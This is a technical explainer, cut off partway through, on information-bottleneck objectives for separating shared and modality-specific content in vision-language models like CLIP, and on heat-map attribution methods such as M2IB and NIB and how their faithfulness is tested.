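# Information bottlenecks for separating visual and textual features in vision-language models

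## Image, text and shared information, and how a bottleneck limits it

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text, either to score how well they match or to write answers about them. The network turns each input into one or more vectors, which mix together everything it has extracted, such as the objects in a photograph, the lighting, or the wording of a caption. An information bottleneck is a training objective that makes these vectors lose information about the input while keeping what helps to predict a chosen target. Researchers use it on vision-language models to find which parts of an image and a caption correspond, to remove what only one of the two contains, or to put shared and unshared content into separate vectors. Papers on the subject call each kind of input, here image and text, a modality.

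### Two kinds of model

CLIP is the standard example of a model that scores matches. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder and text encoder each turn an input into a single vector, called an embedding, in a common space. The match score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. For each batch of N pairs, training computes all N × N similarities and adjusts the weights so that the N true pairs score high and the N² − N false ones score low. CLIP cannot write a sentence, but it can classify a picture by comparing it with a list of candidate captions.

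Most current assistants that answer questions about a picture instead chain a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model (*LRCP*, 2026). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Google's Gemma 3, whose vision encoder splits an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and produces a vector for each. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces the 4,096 vectors to 256, and a linear map gives these the same width as the language model's token vectors. The 256 "visual tokens" then enter the prompt next to the text tokens, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time.

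CLIP combines image and text only in a final similarity score. Models like Gemma 3 mix them across the layers of the language model, which makes it much harder to attribute a vector to the image alone. Gemma 3 also averages 4,096 image vectors down to 256. This is compression in the everyday sense, but it is not an information bottleneck, because the averaging ignores any target and 256 vectors of real numbers can still hold a lot of information.

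### Dividing up what a pair contains

To say how much an image and a caption have in common, one needs a unit. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, write it as

I(A;B) = E log ( p(a|b) / p(a) ),

where E is the average over pairs (a, b) as they actually occur. If b makes a twice as likely as it was before, that pair contributes log 2, which is one bit when the logarithm has base 2. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The quantity is symmetric, it is zero when the variables are independent, and no processing of A can raise it.

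Suppose that each image is determined by two independent fair coin flips, one for the object (dog or cat) and one for the background (beach or forest). Each caption is also determined by two, one for the object, which is the same as in the image, and one for the phrasing (for example, "a photo of a dog" or "dog, photographed"). The image X and the caption Y each contain 2 bits, but together they contain only 3, because the object appears in both. The shared information, I(X;Y), is therefore 1 bit. The background is 1 bit of image-only information, and the phrasing is 1 bit of text-only information.

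The division into shared, image-only and text-only information depends on the caption as much as on the image. If every caption includes a phrase like "on a beach" or "in a forest", the background becomes shared information even though the images are the same. *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2025) calls the shared part the "essence" and the rest "nuisances", though an uncaptioned background is a nuisance only if no task needs it. This division covers only the image and text. With a third variable, such as an answer, there can also be synergy, which is information about the answer that is available only from the image and text together.

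### The objective, with a caption in place of a label

Tishby and colleagues proposed the bottleneck in 1999, in *The information bottleneck method*, and early applications included clustering English words by meaning. In the form that Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, brought to neural networks, an encoder turns an input X into a code Z, and training looks for the encoder that achieves

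max I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X).

Here Y is the target, and β sets the penalty for each bit of information that the code Z retains about the input X. The encoder receives only X, so Z can contain no information about Y beyond what X provides.

In ordinary classification, Y is a label, but image–caption data has no labels. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) illustrates the difference with a picture of a bear. A classifier's training set supplies the label "bear", whereas a captioned dataset supplies a sentence like "This is a picture of a bear", which is itself an input. The paper therefore uses each modality as the other's target, so a good image code should contain information about the text, and a good text code should contain information about the image.

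Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, had already made this substitution for any two views of the same thing, such as two photographs of one object from different angles. They noted that dropping everything the views do not share is harmless only if each view carries all the information the eventual task needs. Two photographs of a chair probably meet that condition when the task is to name the chair. A photograph and a ten-word caption often won't, because people ask about details that captions don't mention. The substitution removes the need for labels, but it makes what counts as relevant depend on what the caption writers chose to include.

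With the caption as Y, the toy world gives these scores:

| Code Z | Bits about the image, I(Z;X) | Bits about the caption, I(Z;Y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 2 | 1 | 1 − 2β |
| Object alone | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Background alone | 1 | 0 | −β |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0 there is no penalty for retaining information, so encoding the whole image scores the same as encoding only the object. For any β between 0 and 1, encoding only the object scores highest. Above 1, the penalty on each bit exceeds the most that bit can add to the score, so the best representation collapses to a constant.

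As β rises in the toy world, the optimal code switches abruptly from keeping the object to keeping nothing, rather than growing gradually coarser. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proved that this switch appears whenever the target is a deterministic function of the input. A plain copy of the target is then optimal for every β from 0 to 1, and at exactly β = 1 many other codes are equally good. The toy world qualifies because the caption's phrasing is unrelated to the image, so predicting the caption comes down to predicting the object. A code that passes the object on with probability α and otherwise outputs a blank keeps α bits about the image and α bits about the caption. Its score is α(1 − β), which is zero at β = 1 whatever α is. The paper also showed that much the same happens when the target is only nearly deterministic,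 so a sweep over β can jump from keeping everything to keeping nothing even when the program running it has no bug.

### Charging only for what the caption lacks

The ordinary penalty, I(X;Z), includes the object bit, even though the first term rewards it. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) avoids this conflict by penalising I(X;Z|Y), the information that the code holds about the image beyond what the caption gives. Because the encoder's only input is the image, this equals I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z).

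Under this conditional bottleneck, the object code incurs no penalty and scores 1 for every β. The whole image scores 1 − β, the background −β and the constant 0. The constant therefore no longer scores highest when β is large.

The conditional form cannot, however, find any code that the ordinary bottleneck could not. Multiplying out its objective gives (1 + β) I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X), which is the ordinary bottleneck with a weight of β/(1 + β) on I(Z;X). Fischer derives the same equivalence in another notation. The conditional form does have two advantages. Its weight stays below 1 however large β becomes, which keeps it out of the range where collapse is optimal. Its penalty is also easier to interpret, because a value of 0 means that the code holds no excess information, whereas an ordinary penalty of 1 bit could come from the object or the background. Fischer uses the term "minimum necessary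 information" for the ideal, a code that holds all the information needed to predict the target and nothing else.

### Replacing the two terms with bounds

In the toy world one can count bits. With photographs and sentences, neither term of the objective is computable.

The penalty I(Z;X) compares p(z|x), the codes that the encoder gives for one image, with p(z), the codes it gives over all images. The encoder supplies p(z|x) directly. But p(z) is an average over every image that could occur, and nobody can evaluate it. Alemi and colleagues put a fixed distribution r(z) in its place, usually a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. This gives

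I(Z;X) ≤ E KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another and is never negative. The right-hand side overshoots by exactly KL( p(z) ‖ r(z) ), the mismatch between the real spread of codes and the assumed one. The toy world shows the cost of a mismatch. If r spreads its probability evenly over four symbols and the object code uses only two of them, the bound comes to 2 bits for a code that holds 1.

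For a Gaussian encoder with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats per dimension. It is zero when every image gets μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes the encoder's output pure noise. To make two images distinguishable, the encoder has to move their means apart or shrink the noise around them, and either change raises the penalty. The noise is essential because I(X;Z) can be infinite if the encoder is deterministic and its output continuous, as *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out in its survey of information theory in multimodal learning. A penalty per bit would then have no finite quantity to act on.

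The reward I(Z;Y) needs p(y|z), the probability of the target given the code. Computing it would mean working backwards from the code to all the images that might have produced it. Alemi and colleagues train a second network, a predictor q(y|z), to guess the target, and obtain

I(Z;Y) ≥ E log q(y|z) + H(Y).

H(Y), the uncertainty about the target before seeing any input, does not depend on the encoder, so training can ignore it. The bound becomes tighter as the predictor improves. The remaining loss is the predictor's error, −log q(y|z), plus β times the KL term, which ordinary gradient descent can minimise.

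Raising a lower bound guarantees at least that much information, so a reward should use a lower bound. A penalty needs an upper bound, because the information can stay high even as a lower bound on it falls. Wen and colleagues make this point about attempts to compress a representation by minimising a lower bound.

Alemi and colleagues tested the trained version on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Error fell to 1.13%, from 1.38% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck. Telling ten digits apart takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and in theory any β below 1 should keep exactly that much information. Yet the best networks kept between 10 and 100 bits by the KL measure, and with a 256-dimensional code the error rose sharply once β passed roughly 0.01. Part of that gap must come from the bound, which penalizes mismatch as well as information, and part from encoders that do not find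 the ideal code. The threshold at β = 1 therefore holds only in theory, and researchers have to find the usable range by trial.

To bound the conditional penalty, Fischer replaces the fixed r(z) with a second encoder b(z|y), trained to predict the image's code from the target. Whatever it fails to predict is the excess. In the toy world, the caption predicts the object code perfectly, so the penalty is 0. It cannot predict the background in the whole-image code, so the penalty there is 1 bit. Federici and colleagues use each modality's encoder as the second encoder for the other, so the penalty becomes a KL divergence between the codes of the two views. This divergence is an upper bound on the conditional penalty, which is more useful than the full I(Z;X) for removing unshared content. Almudévar and colleagues use the same kind of divergence but present it as an upper bound on the full I(Z;X),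 which the toy world contradicts. The object codes from the image and the caption are identical there, so the divergence is 0, while I(Z;X) is 1 bit.

### InfoNCE

A predictor q(y|z) is easy to build for a ten-way label but harder for a sentence or a photograph, because it has to spread probability over every possible sentence or photograph. Radford and colleagues encountered this difficulty while developing CLIP. Their first model predicted the words of each caption, and it learned to recognise ImageNet classes (a standard set of object categories) three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted the caption's words without regard to order. Changing the baseline's task to picking the right caption out of a batch made learning another four times as efficient.

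The loss for picking the right partner is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For a batch of N pairs and a similarity score s,

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log ( exp s(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(xᵢ, yⱼ) ).

This loss is the error of a classifier that has to find caption i among all N captions, given image i. CLIP averages it with the same loss in the other direction, from caption to image, and uses cosine similarity times a learned scale as s. The inequality I ≥ log N − L, which Poole and colleagues were the first to prove without approximation, links the loss to mutual information. Minimising the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the information the two embeddings share.

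The bound can never exceed log N, which is 15 bits for CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proves that some ceiling of this sort is unavoidable. Without assumptions about the data, the mutual information that any method can certify with high confidence grows at most logarithmically with the number of samples.

The bound also underestimates the shared information when that information is well below the bound's ceiling. Given a picture of a dog from the toy world, a perfect matcher can rule out all captions about cats, but about half of the wrong captions also mention a dog, and among those it has to guess. With one shared bit, the bound is 0.50 bits for N = 2, 0.78 for N = 4 and 0.99 for N = 64. A figure in bits taken from an InfoNCE loss should therefore be treated as a lower bound, not a measurement. Ryu, Yeddanapudi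 and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that the shortfall arises because InfoNCE exactly targets a different quantity, which is related to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They corrected the loss so that it estimates mutual information far more accurately, but the correction did not improve the learned representations on later tasks. This counts against the common explanation that contrastive training works because it maximises mutual information.

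InfoNCE has a more basic limitation for separating image and text content. An encoder that outputs only the object and one that outputs both object and background can reach exactly the same loss, because the matcher can ignore the background. In the terms of the table above, CLIP trains at β = 0, and Wen and colleagues class it as pure maximisation of mutual information, with no compression term. Almudévar and colleagues give the example of two pictures of dogs, which can share a caption and still have different embeddings because the image encoder may also record the dog's colour or the number of clouds. A bottleneck can therefore use InfoNCE as its reward but must get its penalty from another source.

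### Three aims under one name

Researchers speak of "disentangling" image and text content for at least three purposes, and success at one says little about the others.

The most modest use of a bottleneck is to mark the relevant inputs. It leaves the model unchanged and only identifies which image regions and words account for the match between image and text. M2IB, the method of Wang, Rudner and Wilson, does this for CLIP. In the toy world, it should highlight the dog's pixels and the word "dog". The embedding still encodes the beach, so a heat map that leaves out the beach is not evidence that the embedding excludes it.

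Removing content that the image and text don't share changes the encoder. Almudévar and colleagues train for this, and in the toy world the ideal result is an image code that contains the object but not the background. Such a code suits matching and retrieval, but it can't be used to tell whether the dog is on a beach.

Learning separate codes avoids that loss by sorting the information instead of discarding any. *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives each modality one code for shared content and another for its own. The shared code should hold as little of the conditional quantity I(Z;X|Y) as possible, and the image-only code should hold as much as possible while overlapping little with the shared one. For the toy image, the object would go in the shared code and the background in the image-only code. *MultiLoReFT*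 (2026) separates shared and modality-specific subspaces by lightly fine-tuning existing models. *RePercENT* (2026) handles more than two modalities by considering them in pairs, since the number of possible shared and unshared parts grows exponentially with the number of modalities. Separate codes can also fail in ways that don't arise when information is only removed. The object may turn up in both codes, or the background may end up in the shared code while the image-only code stays empty.

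## Making a heat map of one image–caption match

A heat map of a match shows which parts of an image, and which words of its caption, CLIP needs to score the two as similar. Wang and colleagues make such maps with M2IB (multi-modal information bottleneck). Their method adds noise inside CLIP wherever it can do so without losing the match, and marks the remaining places. The technique comes from work on image classifiers, which have one kind of input and a fixed list of classes.

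### Noise inside an image classifier

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, took a finished image classifier and left its weights alone. At one layer they replaced each activation r (one number in the layer's output) with the blend

z = λr + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random Gaussian noise and λ lies between 0 and 1. Every activation has its own λ, and together these form a mask. At λ = 1 the activation passes through unchanged, and at λ = 0 the later layers receive only noise. The noise has the mean and variance that the activation shows across many images, so the later layers still receive values in a familiar range.

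The method fits a new mask to each image. It minimises the classifier's error on the target class plus β times the KL divergence, which is an upper bound on the information that gets through. Every λ starts at 0.993, so the classifier begins almost undisturbed. The Adam optimiser then takes ten steps at a learning rate of 1, adjusting a number α, where λ = sigmoid(α). Ten steps can carry α from 5 to about −5, which takes λ down to 0.007. Each step averages over ten copies of the image with different noise. To draw the map, Schulz and colleagues add up the KL divergence over all the channels at each position and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. In a picture of monkeys, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored close to 0.

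Because the KL term is an upper bound on the information that gets through, a score of zero guarantees that the region was not necessary. Noise has replaced everything in it, and the classifier still finds the class. But the classifier may use the region when there is no noise. If a picture contains two dogs, either one is enough for the class "dog", so the mask can hide the other without preventing the classification.

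Fitting a mask can also change the prediction. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, was right on 76.0% of images without a bottleneck and on 98.4% with masks fitted at the preferred β, because the masks hid evidence against the target class. The heat map therefore shows what information would be enough for the classifier to predict the target class, even if it got the image wrong without the mask.

### M2IB step by step

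M2IB keeps this design and puts the caption's embedding in place of the class label. Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model whose image encoder cuts a picture into 49 patches, in a 7 × 7 grid, and represents each patch by 768 numbers. The image map takes seven steps:

1. Run the caption through the text encoder and keep its embedding e.
2. Run the image through the image encoder up to a chosen layer and keep the activations r.
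3. Blend each activation with noise: z = λr + σ(1 − λ)ε, where ε is standard normal noise and σ² sets its variance.
4. Pass the blended activations through the remaining layers to get an image embedding g(z), and take its cosine similarity with e.
5. Subtract β times the KL divergence between the distribution of z and a standard normal prior.
6. Adjust the λs to raise the result, with ten Adam steps on ten noisy copies.
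7. Add up the KL cost over the channels of each patch, and enlarge the 7 × 7 grid to the size of the picture.

For the text map, the image and caption swap roles, and each caption token gets a score. The image and text maps come from separate runs, and each run uses the other input's unmasked embedding as its target.

The cosine similarity in step 4 is a proxy for the information that z holds about the caption. The variational lower bound on that information requires a predictor q(e|z), for which M2IB uses a Gaussian centred on g(z) with a variance of 1 in every dimension. Its log-probability is −½‖e − g(z)‖² plus a constant. Because e and g(z) both have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(e, g(z)), so the log-probability is the cosine similarity plus a constant.

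The variance of 1 is arbitrary, but it affects what β means. A variance of 0.1 would multiply the cosine term by ten, which has the same effect on the best mask as dividing β by ten. So β = 0.1 in M2IB does not mean that a nat about the image is weighted a tenth as much as a nat about the caption. The two terms also differ greatly in scale. Cosine similarity can change by at most 2, while the image layer has tens of thousands of activations, each with a starting penalty of roughly 5 nats. If β = 0.1 multiplied the sum of those penalties, the result would far outweigh the cosine term, so it presumably multiplies their average. Schulz and colleagues dealt with the same problem by dividing β by the number of activations.

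M2IB and the variants described below only mark inputs and do not produce separate visual and textual codes. Each mask applies to one image–caption pair, and the methods output neither a vector of shared content to use for retrieval nor a vector of image-only content to test for leaks.

### One activation by hand

For a single activation r, the cost in step 5 is

½ ( λ²r² + σ²(1 − λ)² − 1 − ln[σ²(1 − λ)²] ) nats.

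With r = 2, it takes these values:

| λ | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.43 | 4.57 | 5.72 |
| 0.99 | 6.07 | 7.22 | 8.37 |

A closed activation has no penalty when the noise variance is 1. The penalty grows without limit as λ nears 1 and the noise vanishes. Much of the penalty at high λ comes from the low noise rather than the size of the activation. At λ = 0.9, an activation of 0 still has a penalty of 1.81 nats, more than half the penalty for an activation of 2.

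The choice of prior also affects the map. M2IB compares every activation with the same standard normal distribution, so it would assign 0.82 nats at λ = 0.5 to an activation that equalled 2 for every image, even though that activation would reveal nothing about any of them. Schulz and colleagues in effect measure each activation in standard deviations from its own mean, so an activation at its mean is assigned 0.32 nats at λ = 0.5, whatever that mean is. A patch in an M2IB map may therefore look bright partly because some activations are large in every image.

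### What the settings do to the map

An activation's score on the map depends on β, even when CLIP uses the activation in the same way. Suppose that raising λ from 0 to 1 for this activation would increase the cosine similarity by 0.35, in proportion to λ, and that the noise variance is 1. The best λ is then 0.06 at β = 1, 0.5 at β = 0.1 and 0.97 at β = 0.01, which gives scores of 0.01, 0.82 and 4.8 nats.

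A smaller β enlarges the highlighted area of the image. Wang and colleagues suggest lowering β when M2IB highlights only a fraction of an object, such as part of a bridge. They advise against extreme values, which let through nearly all the information or almost none. The map's relative pattern looked similar at both extremes, so a reader can't tell from the map alone that β is badly set.

Lower noise variance weakens the mask. At λ = 0.5, the signal in the example is twice the standard deviation of the noise when the variance is 1, but twenty times when the variance is 0.01, so later layers can easily recover it. Closing an activation at that lower variance amounts to setting it close to zero. As the first row of the table shows, a variance below 1 also gives a positive penalty to even an activation that transmits nothing, because its noise no longer matches the prior. A region's score can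 then never reach zero, so the guarantee about unnecessary regions never applies.

The choice of layer is harder to reason about. A bottleneck in an early layer disrupts CLIP's processing before it has built the features, while one in a late layer has little left to influence. Wang and colleagues tried layers 7, 8 and 9 of 12, counting from zero, with three values each of β and σ². In a test that retrains CLIP on degraded inputs, layer 9 with β = 0.1 and σ² = 1 did best for web images, but layer 7 with β = 1 did best for the text of chest X-ray reports.

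Depth also affects what a position on the map means. Schulz and colleagues used convolutional networks, which keep information roughly where it was in the picture. CLIP's image encoder is a transformer, in which every patch can draw on every other patch at each layer, so by layer 9 the vector at the dog's position may contain information about the beach. The encoder also has a "class token", from which it produces the final embedding, and the information that token has already gathered can't be assigned to any region.

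### Pairs that don't match

M2IB has no separate way to detect a wrong caption. It looks for a mask that raises the similarity, and it can often find one even for an unrelated sentence, much as the classifier's masks found evidence for classes it had missed. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call the results forced explanations. They explain them with a theorem about a dataset that mixes good and bad pairs, in which a single objective rewards fitting both. The maps for mismatched pairs are a real problem, but the theorem does not quite describe M2IB, which gives every pair its own mask, so one bad caption cannot distort another pair's map.

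Huang and colleagues' tempered information bottleneck (TIB) replaces the fixed noise variance with one that a small added branch predicts for each input. TIB also divides the matching reward by this variance. If the image and caption remain hard to match, the predicted variance stays high, which weakens the reward and adds stronger noise to the closed activations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a theoretical drawback, which is that an input-dependent noise level can itself reveal something about the input.

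### The Narrowing Information Bottleneck

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) make four criticisms of M2IB and the earlier method it builds on in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*. First, the random noise leads the optimiser to different local optima, so two runs on the same image–caption pair can give different maps. Second, the map changes with the choice of β. Third, KL divergence is never negative, so the map cannot show that a region counts against the match. Fourth, the map shows how much of each activation the bottleneck kept, which is only an indirect measure of that activation's effect on the match.

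The first two are hard to dispute, since Schulz and colleagues reported slight variation between runs and Wang and colleagues described M2IB as sensitive to its settings. On the third, a well-fitted mask should at least hide harmful evidence, so the real loss is the distinction between harmful and irrelevant regions. But Zhu and colleagues show an example where M2IB fails to hide such evidence and highlights a cat's face for a caption about a dog.

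Their replacement, NIB, removes the search for a mask. A single number λ multiplies every activation in the layer:

z̃ = λz + ε,

where z now denotes the layer's original activations and ε has variance σ². The method then takes σ² to zero, which leaves z̃ = λz and no randomness. As λ moves from 0 to 1, the bottleneck is supposed to go from closed to fully open, and NIB gives each activation credit for its part in the change in cosine similarity along the way. With S for the cosine similarity between the resulting embedding and that of the other modality, the score of position i is

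Aᵢ = Σ_c z_ic ∫₀¹ ∂S(λz)/∂z_ic dλ,

where c runs over the channels and the derivative is taken at the point λz. A positive score means that the position raised the match, and a negative one that it lowered it. There is no β, because nothing has to balance two terms. NIB uses ten values of λ and, like M2IB, layer 9.

### Integrated gradients under another name

This formula was already in use for attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined integrated gradients for a function F, an input x and a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of a signal:

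(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da.

Replacing x with the hidden activations z, x′ with zero, F with S, and a with λ gives NIB's score before the sum over channels.

The integral is needed because the gradient at the input alone can miss an effect entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 has raised the output by 1. The average gradient along that path is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. In general the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. NIB's third theorem applies completeness to S, so NIB's scores should add up to S(z) − S(0).

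The equivalence helps anyone who wants a deterministic, signed map, because integrated gradients have well-understood properties. But it also means that the information theory contributes very little. With σ² above zero, NIB's upper bound on the retained information is λ²‖z‖²/(2σ²), which shrinks as λ falls. For one activation of 2 at λ = 0.5, the bound is 0.5 nats at σ² = 1 and 50 nats at σ² = 0.01. As σ² goes to zero, the bound becomes infinite for every λ above 0. In that limit, z̃ is a rescaled copy of z, and anyone who knows λ can recover z exactly by dividing by it. Lowering λ therefore removes no information until λ reaches 0, when all of it is lost.

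Zhu and colleagues state as their second theorem that a smaller λ still means less information in this limit, but the short proof in their appendix uses a different limit, in which two values of λ approach each other. Their other information term, between z̃ and the target, is in practice the cosine similarity for one pair. The bottleneck's only remaining role is to motivate the choice of a path that starts at zero.

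Starting from zero activations needs its own justification. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. CLIP's output may not be close to zero when all its layer 9 activations are zero, because the remaining layers still add their learned constants and produce an embedding with some similarity to the caption. Using a hidden layer also weakens the claim that NIB treats equivalent networks alike. A network could add a fixed vector to this layer's output and subtract it again before the next layer. It would compute the same function, but zero would be a different starting point and the map would generally change. *LIG* (2026), which applies integrated gradients within transformer layers, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Using a token's own vector as the baseline makes that token's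 contribution to itself zero by construction.

### Ten steps and layer normalisation

The sum rule holds for the exact integral, but NIB approximates it with ten values of λ. An operation in CLIP makes the integral along this path hard to approximate.

Layer normalisation takes the vector at each position, subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the vector leaves the result the same, and so does multiplying it by λ = 0.1. Only a tiny constant, added to the variance to prevent division by zero, makes the output fall to zero when λ does. Take a component that lies one standard deviation above the mean in a vector with variance 1, and let the constant be 0.00001. The normalised value is

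λ / √(λ² + 0.00001).

It reaches half its final value by λ = 0.002 and 99.95% by λ = 0.1, so nearly all of the change that the method is supposed to distribute happens before the first of ten evenly spaced steps.

The exact integral of the slope is 1. Approximating it with ten steps at λ = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 gives 0.0012, while steps at 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 give about 32 because the slope at zero is very large. *LibraGrad* (2024) generalises the near-zero result, proving that with a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps, the sum of integrated gradients through layer normalisation tends to zero as the constant does. Individual activations can still receive large scores, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

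CLIP as a whole is less extreme because each transformer block adds its output to its unnormalised input through a residual connection, so λ changes the balance between the two. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) shows that a model built only from normalised attention layers easily became insensitive to the scale of its input, while the residual connections of a full transformer counteracted this. NIB's ten steps can therefore detect real changes in similarity. But at λ = 0.01 each patch still enters the next block's attention layer at almost full strength, and the final drop to S(0) happens in a tiny part of the path that the steps either skip or greatly exaggerate. We should therefore not expect the scores to add up to S(z) − S(0).

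Zhu and colleagues varied the number of steps, and their results for text suggest that the sum has not converged. On Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs, a measure of the similarity lost when the model sees only the top-scoring words rose from 0.38 with five steps to 0.83 with twenty. Lower is better, so the text maps got worse as the approximation got finer. The image results hardly changed. At least for captions, the step count seems to need tuning, much like the β it was meant to make unnecessary.

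The sum rule gives a quick way to check the scores, since S(z) and S(0) each take one pass through the remaining layers. If the scores' total is far from S(z) − S(0), one option is to place many more steps near zero; Sundararajan and colleagues put the normal range at 20 to 300 gradient calls. Another is to start the paths from real activations taken from other images instead of from zero. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) covers baselines drawn from a distribution, for which the scores add up to the output minus its average over the baselines. Using such baselines partly restores the 2020 design, in which a closed activation took values typical of the layer, but it again requires either random sampling or a choice of reference images.

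### Adding cross-attention

*Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution with Cross-Attention Guidance* (Bourigault, Bourigault and Mandic, 2024) introduces CA-M2IB, a variant of M2IB that keeps its noise and KL penalty. M2IB compares the masked image with a fixed caption embedding, but CA-M2IB first passes that embedding through a small attention network, which uses the masked image code to emphasise some parts of the embedding over others. This network adds about 2% to the number of parameters. The optimiser adjusts both the mask and the attention network to raise the cosine similarity.

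Attention over the text lets a patch showing a rare finding on an X-ray be compared with the words that describe it, without the rest of the report diluting the comparison. Bourigault and colleagues saw the benefit mainly for specialised vocabulary and suggest that plain M2IB may be better for common words. However, attention needs individual token vectors to have any effect, and CLIP normally supplies one embedding per caption. With a single vector, the attention weight is always 1.

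A trainable target also makes a high score harder to interpret. The similarity can rise because the mask kept the right patches, or because the attention network moved the target closer to whatever the mask kept. The added network is not part of CLIP, so the map describes CLIP and the network together. In the published equations, the image code is built from the attended caption embedding instead of the image's own activations, which mixes the two inputs more than M2IB does.

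## Testing the heat maps

A heat map that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog looks right whether or not CLIP relied on those pixels. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an edge detector, whose output can resemble a good map even though it does not depend on the model. Researchers therefore try to measure faithfulness, which is how well a map matches what the model relies on. Nobody has a record of what CLIP relies on, so each test measures a proxy. The choice of test matters because M2IB and NIB lead on some tests and trail on others.

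### Confidence drop and increase

The cheapest tests keep what the map marks, remove the rest, and check whether the image and caption still match. Wang and colleagues multiply each pixel by its map score, which fades the unmarked regions. In a caption, they keep the top-scoring half of the tokens and replace the others with padding. If o is CLIP's original cosine similarity for a pair and s is the similarity after this treatment, then

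confidence drop = the average of max(0, o − s),

confidence increase = the share of pairs for which s > o.

A good map should give a low drop, because it keeps what matters, and a high increase, because it removes distractions. The image version doesn't limit how much a map may mark, so a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the picture unchanged and gets a perfect drop of 0. Its increase is also 0, so a reader needs both numbers.

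Wang and colleagues ran these tests on CLIP ViT-B/32 with 2,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, a set of web images with captions, and 500 chest X-rays with text describing the findings. For the X-rays, they used a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology data. Each cell below gives M2IB's score, then the best score among five rival methods. The last column shows results from a retraining test, described further down, where higher is better.

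| Input | Confidence drop (lower is better) | Confidence increase, % | Remove-and-retrain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | 1.11 / 1.12 | 41.55 / 37.41 | 10.59 / 7.66 |
| Web captions | 1.06 / 1.06 | 38.55 / 46.87 | 60.41 / 53.57 |
| X-ray images | 0.55 / 0.81 | 45.92 / 35.08 | 38.7 / 25.46 |
| X-ray text | 2.28 / 1.16 | 35.48 / 57.2 | 16.31 / 15.79 |

M2IB matches or beats the other methods on images. On X-ray text, it loses both confidence tests by a wide margin to RISE, which tries many random masks and records which ones keep the score high. Wang and colleagues reply that short texts suit RISE because it can scan all the possible masks and find the best. (Eight tokens have only 256 subsets, and RISE was allowed 256 text masks.) They add that RISE took 7.8 seconds per pair and M2IB took 1.2. The point about speed is fair, but their explanation also implies that a direct search for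 inputs with high cosine similarity will do well on a test that measures cosine similarity.

M2IB is also such a search. It chooses its mask to keep the cosine similarity high, and the confidence tests then score the mask on the same similarity. Because M2IB adds noise at a hidden layer, whereas the tests fade pixels or drop words, a good score does show that the mask carries over from the hidden layer to the input. It is much weaker evidence that the mask describes how CLIP arrived at the original score.

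Confidence increase can also reward a map for hiding features that lowered the score. Suppose CLIP gives a picture and the caption "a photo of a dog" a similarity of 0.25, and a cat in the corner lowered that score. A faithful map would include the cat, but a map that hides it raises the similarity, which counts as a success.

### Retraining, expert boxes and random weights

Wang and colleagues also used three tests that depend less on M2IB's own objective. In the remove-and-retrain test, they reversed the masking by replacing the top-scoring quarter of each image with its average colour, or the top-scoring half of each caption with padding. They then fine-tuned CLIP on the damaged pairs. The score is the percentage by which this model's loss on undamaged validation pairs exceeds that of a CLIP fine-tuned on intact pairs. If the map found the useful parts, the model should learn little from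 the damaged pairs.

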